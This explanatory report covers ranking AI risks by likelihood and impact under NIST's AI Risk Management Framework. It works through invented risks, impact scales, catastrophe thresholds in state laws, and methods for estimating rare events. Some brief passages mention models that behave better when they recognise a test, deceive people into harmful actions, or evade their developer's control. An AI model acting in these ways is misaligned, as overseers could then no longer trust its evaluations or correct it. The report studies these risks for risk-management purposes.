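# Prioritizing low-probability catastrophic AI risks with likelihood-impact methods

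## What likelihood-impact prioritization is and where the NIST framework asks for it

Likelihood-impact prioritization is a way to decide which risks to address first. An organization lists the harms its work could cause, rates how likely and how bad each would be, and combines the two ratings to rank them. Hospitals, banks, engineering firms and security teams use versions of it, and so do companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI). They don't have enough staff or money to address every possible harm, and the ranking helps managers decide where to start.

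In its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes voluntary guidance for industry, asks organizations to rank risks by likelihood and impact. AI developers have difficulty ranking their risks sensibly because the harms differ so much. Some are common and do fairly little damage, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund. Others have never happened and probably will not happen next year, but would kill a great many people if they did.

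### Likelihood, impact and expected loss

Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a 2% chance per year grows to about 18% over ten years, if the years are independent. All the examples in this section use one year. Impact is the size of the harm if it occurs, in dollars, deaths or some other unit. Many authors call it "severity" or "magnitude".

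When likelihood and impact are both real quantities, multiplying them gives the expected loss. Suppose a company estimates a 30% chance that its AI service will suffer one long outage in the coming year, at a cost of $4 million. The expected loss is 0.30 × $4 million, or $1.2 million. The company will lose either $4 million or nothing that year, and $1.2 million is the average over many such years.

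Standard definitions of risk combine probability and severity but don't specify how to combine them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the European Union's AI Act, in which risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023), the first chapter of the AI RMF, calls risk a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and also "a function of" the two. That function could be multiplication or a colored grid.

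### How a five-by-five matrix works

Few organizations have likelihood and impact figures good enough to multiply. Most instead sort each risk into a category on an ordinal scale, whose levels give an order but not the distances between them. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the numbers don't show how much worse, so the letters a to e would work just as well.

Gipiškis and colleagues catalog risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They wrote the paper so that drafters of standards and codes of practice could copy its text directly. They define likelihood level 1 as anything under 1% and level 5 as anything over 90%. Impact level 5 begins at one death or $10 million. The table fills in the remaining levels with assumptions so that every example can be rated.

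| Level | Likelihood within a year | Impact if the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 90% | a death, or $10 million and up |
| 4 | 50–90% (assumed) | $1–10 million (assumed) |
| 3 | 10–50% (assumed) | the lower levels share everything under $1 million (assumed) |
| 2 | 1–10% (assumed) | as above |
| 1 | under 1% | as above |

The top impact level has a minimum severity but no maximum, so it includes both an accident that kills one person and one that kills a million.

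A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority to each pairing of a likelihood category with an impact category. With five levels on each side, it has 25 cells. The people building the matrix can set priorities by discussing each cell in turn and coloring it red, amber or green. It is quicker to multiply or add the category ranks to get a risk score, then divide the range of scores into bands. For example, likelihood level 3 with impact level 5 scores 3 × 5 = 15 by multiplication, or 3 + 5 = 8 by addition. The grid below uses multiplication and illustrative bands: scores up to 4 are low, 5 to 12 are medium, and 15 or more are high.

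| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 5** | 5 medium | 10 medium | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |
| **Likelihood 4** | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 medium | 16 high | 20 high |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 medium | 15 high |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 medium |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 medium |

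Each risk's priority is in the cell where the row for its likelihood meets the column for its impact. The outage, at 30% and $4 million, has likelihood 3 and impact 4, so it scores 12 and is a medium priority. The company would also need a rule for each band, because the colors alone don't specify what it must do. For example, it could treat high risks before releasing a product, treat medium ones within the quarter, and only review low ones once a year.

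The $1.2 million result for the outage is in dollars, so anyone can compare it with the price of a backup server. The score of 12 has no unit, and a risk that scores 12 is not necessarily twice as serious as one that scores 6. This is one reason matrices can give wrong results for rare catastrophes.

Choosing the bands also means judging what risks people should have to accept. Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a loop in which engineers identify sources of risk, apply countermeasures and decide whether the product is fit for release. They consider one step the hardest for general-purpose AI because it mixes moral and technical judgment. In an established industry, engineers can often look up an accepted threshold in a technical standard, but no such standard exists at the leading edge of AI. Gipiškis and colleagues hold that neither the safety team nor its managers should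 settle the moral part alone, and they want an inquiry into what society as a whole finds acceptable. A company that draws its own matrix has usually settled the moral part by itself, perhaps without noticing.

### Four invented risks

An imaginary developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time) faces the following four risks. The figures are round numbers made up to illustrate the method, not estimates.

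| Invented risk | What happens | Likelihood within a year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model gives customers faulty advice, and the company compensates them | 95% | $2 million |
| B | Private conversations between users and the model leak | 20% | $50 million |
| C | The model helps someone attack infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2% | $5 billion |
| D | The model helps someone release a pandemic pathogen | 0.05% | $1 trillion |

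The company can expect risk A nearly every year and could budget for it almost as a running cost. Risk D has one chance in 2,000 of happening in a given year, so a manager who spent a whole career at the company would very probably never see it. Risk D is about 1/1,900 as likely as risk A but would cost 500,000 times as much.

Measuring all four risks in dollars is a simplification, and a rough one for C and D, where much of the harm would be deaths. The impact scale above puts one death at the same level as $10 million. At that rate, $1 trillion represents 100,000 deaths with no economic damage, which is a small toll for a pandemic. A dollar figure also leaves out who dies and whether anything can repair the loss. The only reason to use dollars is to compare all four risks in one unit.

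The figures in the last column also depend on whose losses are counted. The losses under C and D fall almost entirely on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own legal costs and lost sales would enter far smaller numbers, capped at roughly what the company is worth. NIST uses a broader definition, under which harm can fall on individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet.

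### Where the AI RMF asks for the two ratings

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter of the voluntary framework that sets out what users should do, has four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and organizational culture. In Map, the organization works out what a system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified in Map, and in Manage the organization decides which risks to treat and treats them. NIST does not require a particular order, but it expects most users to set up Govern first and then move to Map. Each function consists of numbered provisions.

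The organization assigns the ratings under MAP 5.1, where it identifies and documents the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", including helpful impacts. It can draw on the expected use of the system, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the development team, or other data. These sources provide enough evidence for risk A, since a company with a customer-service chatbot soon accumulates complaints. For risk D, there are no incident reports and past use offers little guidance, so the estimate depends on outside feedback and "other data".

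NIST's *Framing Risk* warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organization records the risks that it will not or cannot measure, and starts measuring with "the most significant AI risks". If a team's first rough rating under MAP 5.1 is that a risk is minor, the team will therefore measure that risk late and have little chance to find out that the rating was wrong.

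The framework asks for prioritization in MANAGE 1.2. NIST's *Manage*, a page of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, states that organizations prioritize the treatment of documented risks by "impact, likelihood, or available resources or methods". Read literally, the first "or" would let a company rank risks by likelihood alone. It would also let the company put off treating risk D, however large the loss, because it has no good method for doing so.

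In the explanation that follows, NIST repeats the definition of risk and then discusses risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organization is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. NIST notes that resources are limited, that organizations usually assign them according to risk tolerance, and that more serious risks get more attention. It suggests that organizations assign resources in line with their risk tolerance, document how they set that tolerance and spent their resources, and review the tolerance regularly. The documentation questions cover whether the organization has a risk management system, what it has assessed about data security and privacy, and whether an existing governance structure could oversee its use of AI.

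None of the guidance on MANAGE 1.2 mentions rare catastrophes or irreversible harm. It also does not explain how to rank a risk when one rating is high and the other is low, as with A and D, or when nobody can estimate the likelihood. The next provision, MANAGE 1.3, comes a little closer. It suggests prioritizing risks that involve physical safety, legal liabilities, regulatory compliance and negative impacts on people or society, but all four invented risks fit that description, so it does not help rank them. The page's reading lists include a 2022 paper by Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and colleagues on managing catastrophic AI risks, but NIST listed it under MANAGE 2.2, which is about keeping deployed systems useful, and not under MANAGE 1.2.

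NIST deliberately leaves the missing decisions to the organization. *Framing Risk* states that the framework can help to prioritize risk but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". GOVERN 1.3 calls for procedures that set the needed level of risk management according to the organization's own risk tolerance, and its text in the Core gives no formula for combining likelihood with impact. One defense of this restraint is that the same framework has to serve both a hospital buying scheduling software and a developer of frontier models, and a threshold that suited one would not suit the other. The drawback is that a developer can follow MAP 5.1 and MANAGE 1.2 fully with any matrix it likes, including one that ranks risk D last. A separate sentence in the framework treats catastrophic risks as a reason to halt development, but it is not part of the ranking procedure.

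### The framework in December 2026, and the new federal name for AI

Version 1.0 is still the current version. NIST released it on January 26, 2023, and is now revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. As of early December 2026, NIST had not released the new version, and it plans to update the Playbook only afterwards. According to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed this as a task in a March presentation. The definition of risk, MAP 5.1 and MANAGE 1.2 don't involve any of those subjects, although the revision could go further than the plan directed.

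NIST has added to the framework through profiles, which adapt its general guidance to a particular technology or sector. In July 2024 it published a profile for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

Newer federal guidance uses a different term for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), published in the Federal Register on October 2. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order is meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, says agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new reports, websites and policy documents, while existing statutes, regulations and earlier publications keep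 their wording. The order also starts work on a new legal definition. Until Congress acts, the term covers what federal law already counted as AI, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set.

In a US federal document, "super intelligence" can mean a bank's fraud filter. In the technology industry, the one-word form usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because a federal text on "SI risk" may have nothing to do with such an intellect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, uses the new term "super intelligence" throughout a guide for its examiners on credit decisions, payments and customer service.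 The OCC suggests that banks' systems could be classified by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency a bank hands over and the degree of human oversight.

NIST has only partly adopted the new term. Its main topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited the day after the order and now has the new title, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" by the old name. New publications use the new term, including NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers what to do when an AI agent takes serious unauthorized actions during training or testing. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine-learning systems. Some state governments are keeping the old term. California's governor, for example, has ordered state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence". A search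 for current US guidance on AI risk therefore has to use both terms.

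## Writing an impact scale that separates severe harm from catastrophe

Before a company can rate impact, it has to decide where the top level of its scale begins. On the five-level scale above, where level 5 starts at $10 million, risks B ($50 million), C ($5 billion) and D ($1 trillion) all get a 5, even though D's loss is 20,000 times B's.

This is the ceiling effect, in which every loss past a certain size gets the same rating. Level 4 on that scale covers a tenfold range, from $1 million to $10 million. Level 5 has to cover a 100,000-fold range to reach from $10 million to risk D. A manager who sees only the ratings cannot tell level 5 losses apart, however carefully the team estimated them.

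A low ceiling makes sense only for losses the firm bears itself. A firm worth $20 million would go bankrupt after a loss of $50 million or of $5 billion, so telling the two apart would not help its managers plan. For the outsiders harmed under C and D, the size of the loss still matters beyond the point where the firm goes bankrupt.

### A scale in words

A scale can also describe its levels in words. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) provides such a scale for users of the AI RMF who are rating impacts under MAP 5.1. The scale closely follows a table in SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems. It covers effects on the organization's operations or assets, on individuals, on other organizations, or on the "Nation or society as a whole".

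| Level | Adverse effect | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | multiple severe or catastrophic effects | several of the outcomes in the next row |
| High | severe or catastrophic | the organization cannot perform a primary function; major damage to assets; major financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| Moderate | serious | primary functions continue but work significantly less well; significant damage or financial loss; significant harm to people, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
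| Low | limited | primary functions work noticeably less well; minor damage, loss or harm |
| Very low | negligible | no examples given |

The scale counts outsiders' losses, but it does not separate severe harm from catastrophe because it treats "severe or catastrophic" as a single category. One death is enough for a "high" rating, and moving up to "very high" depends on the number of severe effects, not their size. A grid attack that killed patients and ruined businesses would have multiple severe effects, as would a pandemic, so C and D would again share the top rating.

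To fix a different unevenness, Barrett and colleagues suggested that NIST replace the words "serious" and "significant" at the moderate level, so that it would sit more evenly between low and high. They also let users give numerical estimates instead, with their own thresholds for each category, and a developer with risks like C and D has good reason to do so.

### How harm grows to catastrophic size

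Their main addition to NIST's table is a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (the Berkeley Profile; Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the AI RMF for developers of large general-purpose models, has a longer list under Map 5.1.

Some of the factors arise once many people use a model. It could be biased in the same way against a large part of a population, or fail in several critical sectors at once. People could misuse it to make cyberweapons or biological weapons, or to manipulate the public with false images and text. The list also includes physical harm through robots, disruption of the labor market, and objectives that developers specified badly, as when a feed optimized for attention promotes extremist content.

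Other factors are properties of the model, including the ability to deceive people into harmful actions, improve its own algorithms, pursue goals by taking actions, and recognize whether it is being tested. The Profile's summary of the factors also includes loss of understanding and control of a system in real-world use.

Barrett and colleagues expect impact to be greater where more of these factors are present, especially where they interact, but version 1.1 has no scoring system for them. A frontier model that writes code and acts as an agent already has several, so counting them would do little to rank one developer's risks against each other. The list is more useful earlier, when a team is working out how a modest harm could become a huge one.

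Correlation is the factor teams most easily miss when they rate one product at a time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs $1 million. If the systems fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, for a total loss of about $10 million. More than 20 fail in the same year less than once every 500 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 systems run on the same model and share one flaw. In one year out of 100 they all fail together and cause a $1 billion loss, and in the other 99 nothing happens. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but a very bad year costs $1 billion instead of about $20 million. The real gap would be wider, because a hospital whose system fails can usually send patients to a neighboring hospital, which it can't do if the neighbors' systems have failed too.

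A team that rates a single hospital's failure will enter $1 million in both cases. To see the difference, it has to rate the joint failure as a separate scenario. A single hospital is unlikely to know how many others depend on the same model, but the model's developer may well know. Barrett and colleagues advise organizations to take on the risk assessments for which they have substantially better information than others in the supply chain, which clearly applies to the developer here.

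Small harms can also build up over time into a major one without any dramatic event. In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues call this accumulated risk and distinguish it from correlated risk and from compounding risk, in which harm appears only when other problems also occur. A matrix entry for one incident will understate all three.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Two harms of the same size can differ in whether anyone can repair them. Suppose a model helps with two attacks. One damages a power grid at a cost of $1 billion, and engineers restore everything within a year. The other contaminates a city's groundwater, and residents must pay $100 million a year for replacement water from then on.

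If the company counts only the losses in the first year, the grid attack looks ten times worse. After ten years the totals are equal, and after fifty the water has cost $5 billion. The water still costs more when future costs are discounted at 5% a year, because the endless payments are worth $2 billion today. An impact rating therefore needs a time horizon separate from the one-year period used for likelihood. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether any answer in an assessment would change if it covered more than the next year.

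A longer horizon corrects the totals, but they still don't show whether people can recover from the harm. After the grid attack, the company can find and fix the safeguard that failed, and the city recovers fully. In the city with the ruined groundwater, fixing the safeguard won't restore the water. A company that plans to improve its safeguards after each incident is relying on people being able to recover from the first one.

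Harm can be permanent without being expensive. Risk B would cost only $50 million, but once strangers have copied a private conversation, nobody can make it private again, even if the company compensates its users. Risk C would cost $5 billion, 100 times as much, although engineers could replace much of what it destroyed. They could not bring back anyone who died in the blackout, and the $5 billion figure does not separate those deaths from the lost transformers.

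The Berkeley Profile advises considering magnitude as well as likelihood, and singles out impacts with "irreversible effects and catastrophic magnitude". Risk D has both properties. Risk B is irreversible but not catastrophic, so a scale that recorded irreversibility only for catastrophes would leave it out for Risk B.

### Harms without a price or a death toll

Fabricated recordings could decide an election without killing anyone or destroying property, so a scale that measures only deaths and dollars would give this harm the lowest rating. Barrett and colleagues tell organizations to assess effects on democratic institutions, and use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a checklist for harms to individuals. For example, a developer would ask how biased decisions could affect equal protection, or how someone could use the system for surveillance.

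Such questions help find these harms but not rank them. To rank them, the guidance cites criteria from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they have a choice about being affected. The last criterion has no obvious dollar equivalent. A customer can stop using a shopping chatbot, but someone who needs welfare payments cannot avoid the agency's fraud filter.

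A company could instead put a price on rights violations so that every impact fits on one scale, but a price implies that a large enough saving would justify a violation. Under the UN's guiding principles for business, which Barrett and colleagues follow, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate. A verbal rating avoids implying such a trade, but raters will disagree more. Barrett and colleagues accept this drawback in the Profile. They recommend qualitative methods, such as human rights impact assessments, where numbers are not yet feasible, and they warn developers against ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure.

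### Where the law draws the line

US legislators have chosen numbers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

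- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York replaced its original definition with California's in March (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois enacted its law in July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that has not become law, has the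 same two thresholds.

| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage or loss | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | in force |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | replaced |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
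| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act | more than 50 | more than $1 billion, excluding lost equity value | bill |

In a draft federal bill that leaked in October, the AI developer Anthropic used the same figures to set the threshold at which the government could block a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

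The agreement on 50 people is recent. A committee analysis from the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of SB 53 also had a threshold of 100. Dividing the $1 billion threshold by 100 people works out to $10 million per person, and dividing it by 50 works out to $20 million. Deaths and serious injuries count the same at either rate.

Risk C shows how much the classification depends on the model's conduct rather than the size of the loss. If a person directs the attack on the power grid and the model only helps, the incident fits none of the types of conduct in SB 53, even if the loss reaches $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover it, because that bill adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapons for which a model must not provide help that is unavailable elsewhere. Both definitions exclude ordinary malfunctions. For example, if one flaw in a medical model led doctors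 to give 60 patients a fatal dose, neither definition would apply, because the model would not have built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

The definitions also leave out harms that accumulate over many incidents, and damage to elections or rights. SB 53 applies to tangible and intangible property but does not mention lost output, which could be much of the cost of a long blackout. Permanence does not affect whether a risk counts as catastrophic, but it matters for one related term, "critical safety incident". In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model works, qualifies only if it results in death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition, which makes sense because nobody can reverse the theft once copies are circulating.

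A legal threshold has a narrower purpose than an impact scale. It determines whether a developer's duties apply, and a single line that is easy to check may be enough for that. If a company used that line as the top of its own scale, the ceiling would rise from $10 million to $1 billion, but C and D would still share the highest rating.

### A scale for the four risks

The remedy is to make each level ten times the size of the one before and to add as many levels as the scenarios require. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise developers to follow a verbal rating with estimates of deaths or lost years of healthy life, which can reveal that some scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others. The scale below is illustrative and uses the same rate of $10 million per death.

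| Level | Loss | Equivalent in deaths | Invented risk | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $1 million | | | |
| 2 | $1–10 million | | A ($2 million) | repairable |
| 3 | $10–100 million | 1–10 | B ($50 million) | permanent for individuals |
| 4 | $100 million–$1 billion | 10–100 | | |
| 5 | $1–10 billion | 100–1,000 | C ($5 billion) | permanent for individuals |
| 6 | $10–100 billion | 1,000–10,000 | | |
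| 7 | $100 billion–$1 trillion | 10,000–100,000 | | |
| 8 | $1–10 trillion | 100,000–1 million | D ($1 trillion) | permanent for society |

A loss on the boundary goes into the higher level. The scale has no top level, so a pandemic that killed 10 million people would be at level 10. The levels are approximate. Risks three levels apart, such as C and D, could differ by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and the true ratio for these two is 200. The company should therefore keep its dollar estimate next to the level. If the estimate is very uncertain, the company can enter a range of levels, such as 7 to 10 for risk D.

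On this scale, the company could call levels 3 and 4 severe and levels 5 and above catastrophic. That line matches SB 53's $1 billion threshold but not its 50-person threshold, since 51 deaths would be at level 4. Even if both thresholds matched, the company would have to apply the legal test separately, because the test also depends on what the model did.

The permanence column does not change the level. "Permanent for individuals" means that the people affected cannot recover what they lost, as with a death or an exposed secret. "Permanent for society" means that a whole community cannot recover, which would apply to risk D if the pathogen kept circulating permanently. The column separates the two because otherwise any scenario with a single death would get the same mark as a pandemic.

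For harms without a price, the company can agree on a few reference cases and rate new scenarios by comparing them with those cases. It might put the unlawful surveillance of several thousand people at level 3, a national election decided by fabricated recordings at level 5, and the lasting loss of any means to vote a government out at level 8. These placements are moral judgments, so people outside the company should help make them. A hospital buying scheduling software could end its scale at level 4 or 5, but a frontier developer that did the same could not record how much worse D is than C.

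## Estimating the likelihood of a harm that has never happened

An impact scale with enough levels can show how much worse risk D is than risk C. D's likelihood is harder to rate, because no one is known to have released a pandemic pathogen with an AI model's help.

### What a clean record shows

A model that gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 dangerous requests could still have a true failure rate above zero. If it fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 tests, which statisticians call the rule of three.

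If 10,000 tests produce no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 3 in 10,000. If users send a million similar requests a day, the model could give up to 300 dangerous answers a day. Testers would need three million tests with no dangerous answers to lower the bound to one a day.

Even that bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Attackers look for the few requests that work and reuse them, so their requests are not a random sample. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

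Past years provide even less evidence than tests. The public has used AI chatbots for about four years without an AI-assisted pandemic, which puts the upper bound on its likelihood at about 53% a year (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials). Lowering the bound to 0.05% would take about 6,000 years without such a pandemic. The years are also not repeated trials of the same thing, since the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022.

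Cyberattacks have a longer record, but it rarely shows what AI contributed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues note that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to measure what attacks look like without AI.

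### Breaking the scenario into steps

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with reactor accidents. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident from the probabilities of smaller events, such as pump failures, that are common enough to have a track record. The study used fault trees, which start from the accident and work back to combinations of causes, and event trees, which start from a first failure and follow what could happen next.

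The same approach works for risk D in simplified form. The table uses three invented sets of inputs.

| | Less pessimistic | Central | More pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try within a year | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that the model gives a group decisive help | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that an attempt with such help causes a pandemic | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| **Likelihood within a year** | **0.001%** | **0.05%** | **0.5%** |
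| Expected loss at $1 trillion | $10 million | $500 million | $5 billion |

In the central column, the product is 5 × 10% × 0.1% = 0.05%. This is the expected number of pandemics per year, which for numbers this small nearly equals the probability of at least one. Help is "decisive" if the attempt would have failed without it. Without that condition, the company would also count attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

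The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 5 for the number of groups, 12.5 for decisive help and 8 for the last step, which multiply to a 500-fold range. The exercise is still useful because it shows the team that decisive help is the most uncertain input. It is also the input the company can best investigate, by running an uplift study that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. In November 2026, NIST published a draft guide to such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and asked for comments by February 22.

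Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can give a misleading estimate. An expert who assigns a 50% chance to each of ten steps ends up with about 0.1% overall, even if they would have said 5% when asked about the whole attack. Part of the gap can arise because the model leaves out ways to get around a step. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, accept that using finer steps misses some real-world routes that an expert's overall judgment might have included. Modelers normally add a "leak" term to account for such routes, but the SaferAI team set it to zero for simplicity.

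Inputs can also be correlated. A model good enough to give decisive help a quarter of the time would probably attract more groups. Suppose each of the three inputs is equally likely to take its low, central or high value. If they vary independently, the average likelihood for risk D is about 0.08%. If all three are always low, central or high together, it is 0.18%. Jackson and colleagues say most current models assume independence and rarely justify it.

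### Finding scenarios to estimate

A careful estimate of the risk from one pathway doesn't include the risk from pathways that nobody wrote down. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many current methods therefore produce lower bounds on the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) states that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

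Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to make the search for possible harms more systematic. Assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (such as the tools it can use) and the areas of society it could affect. For each one, they consider how competence or incompetence could cause harm. They trace pathways forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system, and document their assumptions.

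Assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They then choose from bands of odds that span orders of magnitude, which suits inputs as rough as those for risk D. Murray and colleagues consider the method systematic but say it can produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues call it robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors.

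In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that no one has imagined, and they worry more about the last group. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently assign each one a probability and a loss. The two groups would repeat the process, and each round would move some events out of the unimagined category.

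The proposal builds on an existing practice. In 2024, a US federal terrorism insurance program had insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. This precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate their losses but not the chance of such a bomb. Underwriters can use property records to value contaminated buildings, but they have no comparable records for estimating how often someone will use an AI model to make a pathogen.

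Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the process would give better-calibrated estimates than observed history alone. They also expect it to restrain exaggerated fears, since a writer who has to spell out every step may find one of the steps very unlikely.

### Why an average and a best guess can rank D differently

With equal weight on the three results for risk D, the mean is (0.001% + 0.05% + 0.5%) / 3, or about 0.18%, which is more than three times the central figure of 0.05%. The high estimate accounts for most of the mean because it is 0.45 percentage points above the central figure, while no low estimate could be more than 0.05 points below it.

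The choice of figure can change the ranking even when the underlying beliefs stay the same. Suppose a team gives the low result a 60% chance of being right, the central result 30% and the high result 10%. The most probable value is 0.001%, which gives risk D an expected loss of $10 million, well behind risk C's $100 million. The weighted average is about 0.066%, which gives D an expected loss of about $660 million and puts it ahead of C. The average is the correct figure for comparing expected losses because it includes the 10% chance that the likelihood is much higher.

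People asked for a single number tend to report the value they think most probable, according to research cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper warns that combining such values across experts and steps is statistically unsound. Murray and colleagues therefore also ask each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values and for their confidence that the truth lies between them, then fit a probability distribution to the answers. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution with a mean of (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most probable value. Applied to the three results for risk D, this formula would give about 0.12%, still more than double the central figure.

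In a study of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, a few very high values pulled the average of the human experts' risk distribution above its interquartile range. In two other scenarios, simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which helped lower the average enough that AI appeared to reduce the risk.

### What experts estimate, and how far they disagree

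For steps that have no data, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect numerical judgments. In the protocol SaferAI follows, experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and then revise their numbers. The experts don't have to agree, and the researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

SaferAI began with a pilot on one step of a cyberattack, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group without AI would succeed in creating and deploying malware. They then considered five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of tests for AI models. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these puzzles. For each one, the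 experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

The participants put the chance at 30–35% for the models available at the time, which far more capable ones have since replaced. For a model that could solve all the puzzles, the estimate rose to 40–65%. The range is wide because two discussion groups given the same materials disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of one group settled on 55–60%, while the two in the other both chose 33%. The first group argued that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that well-defined puzzles reveal little about the messy work of running malware. The groups disagreed about what the puzzle scores mean, so more scores would not have settled the matter.

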